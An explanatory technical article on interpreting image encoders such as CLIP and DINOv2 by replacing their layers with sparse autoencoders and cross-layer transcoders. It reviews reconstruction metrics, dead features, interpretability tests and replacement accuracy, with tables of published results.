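# Sparse replacement models and attribution graphs for image encoders

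## Image encoders and the idea of replacing their parts with readable ones

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or more numbers that summarises what the picture contains. A search engine can compare this embedding with those of other pictures, and a classifier can use it to assign a label. The embedding alone does not show how the network arrived at it, for instance whether the label "boat" came from the hull or from the water around it. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to find out by replacing parts of the encoder with substitutes. Each substitute does nearly the same job as the original part, but with a small number of active units that a person can hope to name. The researchers trace an output backwards through those units towards the patches of the picture.

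### How a vision transformer works

The encoders covered here are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer gets its sequence by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels cut into patches of P × P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image yields 196 patches at P = 16 and 49 at P = 32. Model names include the patch size, so ViT-B/32 is the "Base" size with 32-pixel patches.

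A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the Base model. The network then adds a learned vector that represents the patch's position, and the sum is called a patch token. The sequence also includes a class token, written [CLS], which does not correspond to any patch and starts out the same for every image.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the Base model, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for every token it computes a set of weights over all the tokens, then adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own learned weights. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small network with one hidden layer, 3,072 units wide in the Base model, and it transforms each token separately, without looking at the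 others. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens entering layer $\ell$, and LN for a normalisation step that rescales each token, the whole layer is

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

Attention and MLP layers each add to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. The vector at any depth is therefore its starting value plus everything that earlier layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) bases its method for language models on this additive structure. Tracing is possible because one can separate the sum into each layer's contribution.

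Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the class token after the last layer as the representation of the picture. That token starts with no information about the picture, so any it has at the end must have come through attention.

### Three encoders

Three encoders recur in this research. They share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. The simplest is the supervised vision transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a classification head to the class token and trained the network on labelled pictures to output one score per category. For this encoder, the question "why boat?" clearly means asking why the boat score is high.

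CLIP has no fixed categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, raising the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the image and text embeddings of each true pair and lowering it for mismatched pairs. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each candidate category, such as "A photo of a dog.", and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard test of picture classification, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. CLIP also learned to read printed words in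 pictures, so a misleading word on an object can cause it to misclassify the object.

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder of the same name on 142 million images and no text. The training uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. Both receive crops of the same picture, and the training moves the student's output at the class token towards the teacher's. Another objective hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's earlier weights, so it contains no outside knowledge. Oquab and colleagues argued that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on them limits what the encoder retains. Training without captions also means that DINOv2's output has no categories or words attached.

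### Why single neurons are hard to read

The natural way to study such a network is to find out what makes each of its neurons, the individual units of a layer, respond. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network (an older type of image classifier that slides small filters across the picture). This often worked. They found families of neurons that detect curves at different orientations, and a neuron that responds to dog heads from any angle. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When they generated images to excite this neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it was not responding to some subtle feature the three share.

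Such polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one connection stands for 25 relationships that nobody can separate. Olah and colleagues saw this mixing arise in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and guessed that it lets the network save neurons with little loss, because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

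Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested the guess in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. They gave a model five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When all the features were active most of the time, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions this close together interfere, so when one feature is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too. This interference seldom does harm when features are rare, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter some of it out. A space with n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially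 with n.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, but it fits what people see in them. Vision transformers seem to be badly affected. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes them as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, with attention further obscuring the flow of information.

### Rebuilding an activation, imitating a computation

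If the meaningful units are directions, more numerous than the neurons and mostly inactive, then one can try to learn a dictionary of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for the activations at one place in the network. In the version that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies to every layer of all three encoders, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

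Here $x$ is an activation, for example one token's vector in the residual stream, and $z$ is a much longer list of feature activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to bring the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. Each feature has a direction it detects, which is a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and a direction it adds to $\hat{x}$, which is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In blind ratings, both specialists and lay participants found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons at every depth.

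An SAE describes the activation at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from there to the next point. To connect a feature before an MLP layer to one after it, a researcher has to go through thousands of MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the connection found on one input may not hold on the next. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrated this with a language model. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but it can't show whether English surnames would do the same or whether the Polish feature always has this effect.

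Their remedy was the transcoder, which has almost the same form as an SAE but a different training target:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \text{trained to minimise}\ \ \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, $z$ is again the list of feature activations, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises having many of them active. (Some later versions use TopK instead of the penalty.) An SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input $x$, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates the layer's computation and can replace it. The nonlinearity is now inside the features, so the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a number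 that depends only on the learned weights and is the same for every input.

That fixed number is useful, but it does not fully explain the model. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to interpret language-model features from such weights alone and found that the weights can be misleading when a feature depends on context. Transcoder features do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a language model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. This is a small sample, and it comes from a text model. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, still chose transcoders over SAEs for CLIP and DINO encoders, based on the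 same reasoning about connections.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) supplied the remaining terms. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A replacement model is the original network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. An attribution graph covers a single input. Its nodes include the features active on that input and whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones, up to the output being studied. These graphs are much simpler with CLTs because each feature can contribute to several layers.

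In an 18-layer language model, the substitute built with the largest CLT of Ameisen and colleagues predicted the same next word-piece as the original on about half of the test prompts. That is a wide gap, even though the test was made harder by leaving out prompts that the original completed with high confidence. They also raise a more serious concern, that a substitute may produce the right output by a different mechanism. They therefore altered features and checked whether the original model changed as the graph predicted, which it mostly did.

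### From vision to language and back

The method began with image models, when Olah and colleagues traced small circuits in InceptionV1 by hand. One of these circuits has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which inhibit each other before a later layer combines them. Polysemantic neurons limited this work, and the tools for dealing with them matured on language models. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters in 2024, and in March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to build attribution graphs for models including the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers soon brought these tools back to vision. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained CLTs on CLIP. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026),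 Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced circuits in a model that answers questions about images. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended the approach to image generators, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) adapts the transcoder idea to CLIP's attention heads.

### Where images differ from text

Many of these techniques rely on assumptions about text, including that the input is short. Circuit studies of language models mostly use short prompts, while a vision transformer handles dozens to hundreds of patch tokens, and sometimes far more. The encoder in the model that Yang and colleagues studied, for example, cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that a graph of every token-to-token interaction would be too large to read, and averages each feature over all tokens.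 This keeps the graph small, but the graph no longer shows where in the image a feature was active.

Image patches also have no names, so there is no vocabulary of patches to compare a feature with. In a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues could compare a feature's detecting direction with the whole vocabulary and read off the best matches. For one feature these were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which make its label fairly obvious. Yang and colleagues found features readable when they fired on text tokens, whereas activations on image tokens "remain opaque". To label an image feature, somebody has to look at many example pictures or supply descriptions from outside. Ding and colleagues had a language model list what was visible in each picture and then correlated the features with that list, so their labels can only be as detailed as the lists.

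Pictures are also two-dimensional, and a vision transformer has to learn this almost from scratch, because its position vectors start training with no information about which patches are neighbours. Every patch can draw on every other, whereas a token in the language models that Dunefsky and colleagues studied draws only on the tokens before it. Features can also depend on the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature that detects L-shaped corners when they line up with the grid, but not when they fall across several patches. Chatzoudis and colleagues add that the class token plays a different role from the patches, while text tokens are all of one kind.

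Finally, an attribution graph needs a starting point. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) states that the graph explains a single number, which for a language model is usually the score of the next token. For a supervised vision transformer, this number can be a class score. For CLIP, it can be the similarity between the image and a chosen text. DINOv2 outputs only a vector, so the researcher must first decide which number to explain.

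## Sparse dictionaries trained on image encoders: sparsity, dead features and accuracy

If a dictionary reconstructs activations poorly, an attribution graph built from it describes a network that differs from the encoder. The graph also becomes unreadable if hundreds of features are active on every patch. Researchers check for these problems with four measurements, which apply to both SAEs and transcoders.

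L0 is the number of features with a non-zero activation on one token, usually averaged over many tokens. Explained variance, or R², is the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary rebuilds:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, and both sums run over many tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Dead features are entries that never, or almost never, become active. If 90% of a dictionary's 50,000 entries are dead, it has only 5,000 in practice.

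The fourth measurement is the effect on the encoder's own performance. The researcher swaps the rebuilt activation in at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and checks how far the classification loss moves (the loss is low when the correct label gets a high probability). Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, the paper on their open toolkit for studying vision transformers, also set the activation to zero for comparison. The share of the loss that the dictionary recovers is then

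$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{rebuilt}}}{L_{\mathrm{zero}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}}.$$

Explained variance and recovered loss can disagree. Explained variance covers everything in the activation, whereas the loss registers only what affects the labels.

### How training sets the sparsity

With an L1 penalty, the λ term in the transcoder formula above, a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody knows in advance which λ will give which L0, so Joseph and colleagues tried values across eleven powers of ten. The penalty also acts on the size of each activation, so it weakens features that should be strongly active. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares them with two other designs.

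TopK fixes L0 directly, so a patch of empty sky gets as many active features as a patch showing a face. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active features can vary between tokens but averages k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, which also lets L0 vary between tokens. The Prisma toolkit supports JumpReLU, but the dictionaries released with it use either ReLU with an L1 penalty or TopK.

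Features die because a feature that never makes the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, which *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes for CLIP. This loss temporarily activates the dead features that came closest to being active and trains them to reconstruct the error $x - \hat{x}$ left by the live features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses 256 dead features at a time and gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32. Joseph and colleagues used ghost gradients, another loss term with the same purpose.

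### What the Prisma dictionaries show about CLIP

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after each of the twelve layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, numbered 0 to 11. Each SAE has 49,152 features for 768-dimensional activations and was trained for one pass over the ImageNet training images. Some SAEs cover all 50 tokens of an image (49 patches and the class token), while others cover only the class token or only the patches. The table gives results for five layers.

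| Layer | L0, all tokens (L1 training) | L0, class token (same SAE) | Explained variance, class token (TopK, k = 64) | Features alive (same TopK SAE) | Loss with rebuilt class token (original 6.7622) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 | 90% | 47% | 6.7622 |
| 3 | 2,054 | 78 | 95% | 5% | 6.7622 |
| 6 | 1,718 | 321 | 92% | 29% | 6.7622 |
| 9 | 1,534 | 1,053 | 85% | 99% | 6.7616 |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 | 84% | 98% | 6.7578 |

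The class token gains information as it passes through the layers, with 40 active features after the first and 1,189 after the last. The share of live features in the class-token SAEs also rises with depth, except for an odd value at layer 0. Early layers probably have many dead features because the class token does not yet vary enough to need all 49,152, rather than because training failed.

A companion paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), reports 300 to 700 active features per patch token, compared with 20 to 50 per token for SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. In every layer, patches near the centre of the picture had more active features than those at the edge.

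The counts differ even for the same encoder and dictionary size, with 300 to 700 in the companion paper and 1,100 to 2,100 in the table. They depend heavily on λ. In the SAEs trained only on patches, layers 9 and 11 have about 850 and 830 active features and an explained variance of 99%. Layer 10, where the chosen λ was over a thousand times larger than in layer 9, has 89 active features and an explained variance of 72%, but still recovers 98.9% of the loss.

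### Do pictures need more active features than text?

In the *Prisma* paper, Joseph and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the gap. First, images may hold more information per token. Second, patches are coarse. CLIP-B/32 covers a whole image with about 50 tokens, whereas GPT-2 can take 1,024. Dividing 500 features by that twentyfold difference gives 25, a normal figure for language, although someone reading a graph still faces 500 features at each patch. Third, class and patch tokens differ statistically, so one setting may not suit both. Fourth, the training recipes come from language models and may not suit images.

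Results from TopK training suggest that sparsity and accuracy depend on the training recipe. In Joseph and colleagues' tables, the L1-trained SAE for the class token at the last layer uses 386 features and explains 65% of the variance, while the TopK version uses 64 and explains 84%. Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 30 on patch tokens and explained 90.1% of the variance at the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 and 96.1% at the second-to-last layer of DINOv2's Base model. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) also found that TopK needed far fewer features on DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, though it explained slightly less variance. Their ReLU SAE explained 83% with 379 active features, and their TopK SAE explained 79% with 64.

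A few dozen features can rebuild most of a patch's activation, but that doesn't show that they are the right features. Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic features in their TopK SAEs with k = 64 and 128, and suspected that k was too low. A small k may force the dictionary to combine several things into one feature.

The appendix of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* has the most systematic look at this trade-off. It varies k and the number of features f for every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, and fits the reconstruction loss with

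$$L(f,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}.$$

The fit accounts for at least 99% of the variation in the loss. The second term does not contain f, so for a given k, some error remains however large the dictionary is. The study accepted only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a larger k or more features to reach that level, but the last two layers needed fewer features, possibly because they are so close to the output.

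*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* is an open release of eight SAEs for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, each from a different layer of the residual stream, with 65,536 features and k = 32. Each was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images, whereas one pass through ImageNet with CLIP-B/32, as in Prisma, gives only about 64 million tokens. The release reports raw squared error, so its accuracy cannot be compared with that of the other dictionaries. Outer patches were easier to reconstruct than central ones, which agrees with the higher L0 that Joseph and colleagues found at the centre. Layer 20's features were the clearest in an automated interpretability test, though the release says it has shown nothing "to a high degree of rigor".

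### When the substitute has a lower loss than the encoder

Surprisingly, putting the rebuilt class token into CLIP from layer 7 onwards slightly lowers the model's loss, and the recovered share at layer 11 is 103% (last column of the table). Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say that the mechanism is unclear.

The size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing the scale. Guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.908, which is also about what CLIP gets when its activation is set to zero. CLIP's normal loss of 6.762 is barely better than guessing, which is strange for a model that classifies ImageNet pictures well. The likely explanation is that the loss comes from raw cosine similarities, without the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies them before turning them into probabilities. In that case the loss is roughly

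$$L \approx \ln 1000 - (s_{\mathrm{correct}} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_{\mathrm{correct}}$ is the picture's similarity to the correct label and $\bar{s}$ its average similarity to all labels. On this reading, the SAE widened the average gap from 0.146 to 0.150. That need not change the label of a single picture.

The recovered share can also mislead by itself. Zeroing the output of CLIP's last MLP layer raises the loss by only about 0.006, and an SAE for that output lowers the loss by about 0.003, so it scores 136%. In DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs at several middle layers also lowered the loss, at best from 1.885 to 1.869. Their single-layer transcoders for CLIP never lowered the loss and recovered between 84% and 98% of it, mostly with k set to 512 or more.

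An accurate substitute would reproduce the encoder's behaviour, including its mistakes. A lower loss is therefore evidence that the substitute behaves differently, even if its labels are better. The TopK SAE at layer 11 drops 16% of the variance in the class token. If the dropped part led CLIP to a wrong label, a graph of the remaining features cannot explain the mistake. The Prisma tables also include a similarity score, apparently between the encoder's output with and without the SAE, which falls from 0.99998 at layer 0 to 0.949 at layer 11, where the loss improved most.

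Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet and then fitted a linear classifier to the SAE features instead of the original embedding. With DINOv2, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes. Fitting a classifier is not the same test as putting the reconstruction back into the encoder, but the result shows that a dictionary can preserve accuracy on the kind of images it was trained on and still reduce it substantially on others.

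### Whether people can understand the features

There is fairly good evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than raw neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* collected blind ratings of 640 features and neurons per layer, and found that features in the early and late layers were easier to interpret than those in the middle layers. Some middle-layer features responded to things like the narrow space between two objects.

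Olson and colleagues used WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that includes all the ImageNet classes, to look for features that cover a whole higher category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 of the 491,520 SAE features (about 0.1%) covered their category almost completely, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the original units.

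Beattie and colleagues tested whether single features match labelled objects in ADE20K, a collection of pictures with an object label for every pixel. They did not use the labels to train the SAE. The ReLU SAE had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3 (1 would be a perfect match) for 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for principal component analysis, a standard way to find directions in data. They also tried a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that its first features alone give a rough reconstruction. It had only 6.5 active features per patch and explained 41% of the variance, far less than the ReLU SAE, but it matched 41% of the classes.

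In the companion paper, Joseph and colleagues tested features causally by raising one at a time to a very high value and checking which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched to the picture. Of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 pushed the output clearly towards a small set of words. The rest had a diffuse effect or hardly any, which may mean that they do little, that they only work together with others, or that the list lacks the right word.

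In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report the most sceptical result. They captioned each square of a 4 × 4 grid over the pictures and gave a language model the captions and one feature's activations. The model generated a possible description of what the feature stood for, then used it to predict the feature's activations on other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Almost all their SAEs explained more than 90% of the variance, but the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Neither this score nor an existing measure of feature purity correlated strongly with explained variance, sparsity or the other usual measures.

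This shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee readable features, but it is weaker evidence against *sparse* dictionaries than it seems. The TopK SAEs kept 20% of their 12,288 features active, or about 2,460, and the L1-trained ones about half. Both had more active features than the activations have dimensions (384 or 768). A third type, which picks 100 features one after another, was the only one with a low L0, and it had the best average score in six of nine combinations of encoder and image dataset. Chiaburu and colleagues also average the purity measure over all pairs of images, so a feature active on one image in a hundred cannot score above about 0.0001, however pure it is.

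Their check against human judgement is also small. Sixteen people judged two features, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's scores (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### Features of local and global scope

A feature labelled "dog" might respond to fur in one patch or to evidence from the whole picture. To tell these apart, Ro and colleagues cut two crops from a picture, offset by one patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but slightly different surroundings. They measured how far a feature's activation moved across the shared patches. A feature tied to local content stays on the same patches, while one that depends on the wider picture can move to others.

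A cut-off chosen from the shape of the distribution split the features in CLIP ViT-B/16 into 17,329 local and 7,247 global ones. The global features were mostly active on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large vectors. These tokens often sit on plain background and seem to store information about the whole picture. The global features' average activation, summed over the group, was 83 on outlier tokens and under 2 on all other patches.

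Removing the local features from the patch embeddings cut the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier from 74.8% to 64.9% and more than halved the score for labelling every pixel. Removing the global features raised ImageNet accuracy to 75.5%. In CLIP ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution, however, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy.

This affects how to read any graph that leads back to patches. A feature that is active on a patch of sky may be unrelated to the sky, because the encoder may be using that token only to store information about the whole scene.

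### Whether a second training run finds the same features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries. Citing earlier work, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that features may be unstable across runs, split into several related ones, or mix several things together, so they call them "candidate" features. They combine two tests to follow a feature through an encoder's training. The first applies the original SAE at other layers and training stages. The second searches an SAE trained separately at that layer and stage for the feature that ranks the same pictures most similarly.

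In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal SAE to make dictionaries more consistent between training runs. It restricts each direction in the dictionary to a weighted average of real activations, which limits how much separate runs can differ. The Prisma dictionaries for CLIP lack this restriction. Joseph and colleagues released one set of weights for each configuration and did not report how many features would reappear in a second run.

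## Replacing CLIP's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders

The SAEs in the previous section reconstruct activations at a single layer and leave the rest of the encoder unchanged. Tracing an output back to the image patches requires substitutes at every layer, and these have to work together. To test whether they do, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate all twelve MLP layers of CLIP's image encoder, ran the encoder with the CLT in place of those layers, and measured how often it still chose the right label for an image.

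Replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) hardly changes accuracy if only the class token goes through the CLT. If the patch tokens go through it as well, CLIP ViT-B/32 loses about ten percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

### How the cross-layer transcoder works

At each layer $i$, the CLT reads the vector $x_{i,t}$ of token $t$ at the same point as the MLP does, after attention and normalisation. A matrix $E_i$ and a sparsifying function $\phi$ turn this vector into feature activations:

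$$z_{i,t} = \phi(x_{i,t}E_i).$$

Chatzoudis and colleagues compared three versions of $\phi$: JumpReLU, TopK and Abs-TopK. TopK is here called ReLU-TopK because it sets negative values to zero first. Abs-TopK keeps the $k$ values largest in magnitude, including negative ones, so a feature can also subtract its direction from the output.

Each pair of source and target layers has its own decoder matrix, and the rebuilt output at layer $j$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

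$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_i W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j}.$$

For an encoder with only three layers, Chatzoudis and colleagues write this out as

$$\hat{y}_1 = z_1W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{1\to1},\qquad \hat{y}_2 = z_1W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{1\to2}+z_2W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{2\to2},\qquad \hat{y}_3 = z_1W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{1\to3}+z_2W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{2\to3}+z_3W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{3\to3}.$$

This decoder is triangular because no feature can affect an earlier layer, so the matrices fill only one half of a grid of source layers against target layers. Like an MLP, the CLT processes each token separately. A feature active on one patch can change later MLP outputs at that patch, but it affects other patches only through the image encoder's attention.

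Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\mathcal{R}(z_\ell).$$

The two TopK versions need no penalty. For JumpReLU, $\mathcal{R}$ is the average over features and tokens of $\tanh(c\,\|W_f\|\,|z_f|)$, where $W_f$ concatenates feature $f$'s output directions at all layers and $c$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely increases once a feature is strongly active, whereas an L1 penalty keeps growing. The factor $\|W_f\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its output directions. This penalty comes from the language-model CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues.

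Chatzoudis and colleagues used two CLIP encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, and three image datasets: CIFAR-100, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes). They trained eighteen CLTs, one for each combination of encoder, dataset and $\phi$. They trained each CLT for ten epochs on all tokens and kept CLIP's weights fixed. The TopK versions use $k = 128$. An expansion factor of 16 gives 16 × 768 = 12,288 features per layer.

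Although its activations are sparse, a CLT of this size has about 850 million weights, roughly fifteen times as many as the MLPs it imitates, because twelve layers need twelve encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices. The figure of 128 active features is per source layer. The last layer's MLP output can draw on features from all twelve layers, so up to 1,536 active features help reconstruct it at each token.

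### Which layers are hardest to rebuild

With ReLU-TopK, the cross-layer transcoder for ViT-B/32 explains 91% of the variance in the MLP outputs on CIFAR-100, averaged over layers. It explains 96% or more in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9 (counting from 0). With JumpReLU or Abs-TopK, explained variance drops to 80–84% in the deeper middle layers.

ViT-B/16 has higher explained variance than ViT-B/32 in all nine comparisons. With ReLU-TopK, it reaches 94% on CIFAR-100 and 95% on ImageNet-100, compared with 90% for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100. Chatzoudis and colleagues suspect that smaller patches each hold less information, which makes their activations easier to imitate, but they did not test this. Another possible reason is that ViT-B/16 has four times as many patches per image, so ten passes over the same images supply about four times as many training examples.

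For comparison, the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer language model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. If both groups normalise the error the same way, the much smaller CLTs for CLIP are about as accurate. They also approximate a smaller network on a narrower range of inputs.

### Errors that pass from layer to layer

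The figures for explained variance describe a CLT that always receives correct inputs. Each encoder matrix reads the activation that the original CLIP produces at that layer, so a mistake at layer 2 has no effect on the test at layer 3. In a working replacement model it does. The rebuilt output at layer 2 goes into the residual stream, the next attention layer mixes it with other tokens, and the CLT's encoder at layer 3 reads the result. With primes for activations in the modified network, the CLT now computes

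$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{i\le\ell} z'_i W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to\ell},\qquad z'_i = \phi(x'_iE_i).$$

Chatzoudis and colleagues use the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to replace every MLP from a chosen layer through the last, which they call cascaded replacement. If they start at layer 7, layers 0 to 6 keep their original MLPs, but the CLT still uses features from those layers to help reconstruct the later outputs. Cascaded replacement is a harder test than reconstruction because errors build up and the CLT receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

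They then had CLIP classify the test pictures from the category names alone. The table gives the accuracy for ReLU-TopK, in per cent.

| Pictures | Encoder | Original | Class token, layers 0–11 | All tokens, layers 7–11 | All tokens, layers 0–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | B/32 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | B/16 | 65.97 | 65.92 | 65.56 | 58.82 |
| COCO | B/32 | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
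| COCO | B/16 | 43.56 | 43.62 | 43.58 | 42.08 |
| ImageNet-100 | B/32 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |
| ImageNet-100 | B/16 | 84.34 | 84.02 | 84.32 | 80.94 |

Replacing every MLP for the class token alone leaves accuracy within half a point of the original in all six rows. Replacing them for all tokens lowers accuracy by 4.0 to 11.5 points for ViT-B/32 and by 1.5 to 7.2 points for ViT-B/16. Nearly all of this loss comes from replacing the MLPs for patch tokens. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32, sending only the patches through the CLT gives 51.12% accuracy, the same as sending all tokens through it.

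Accuracy also depends on the choice of $\phi$. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100, JumpReLU keeps accuracy at 83.12% with every MLP layer replaced, 1.2 points below the original model, while Abs-TopK drops to 70.78%. Chatzoudis and colleagues do not report how many features JumpReLU keeps active, so the accuracy figures alone don't show that it is the best choice for that encoder. It may use more than the 128 features that the TopK versions allow, which would make a graph built from it harder to read.

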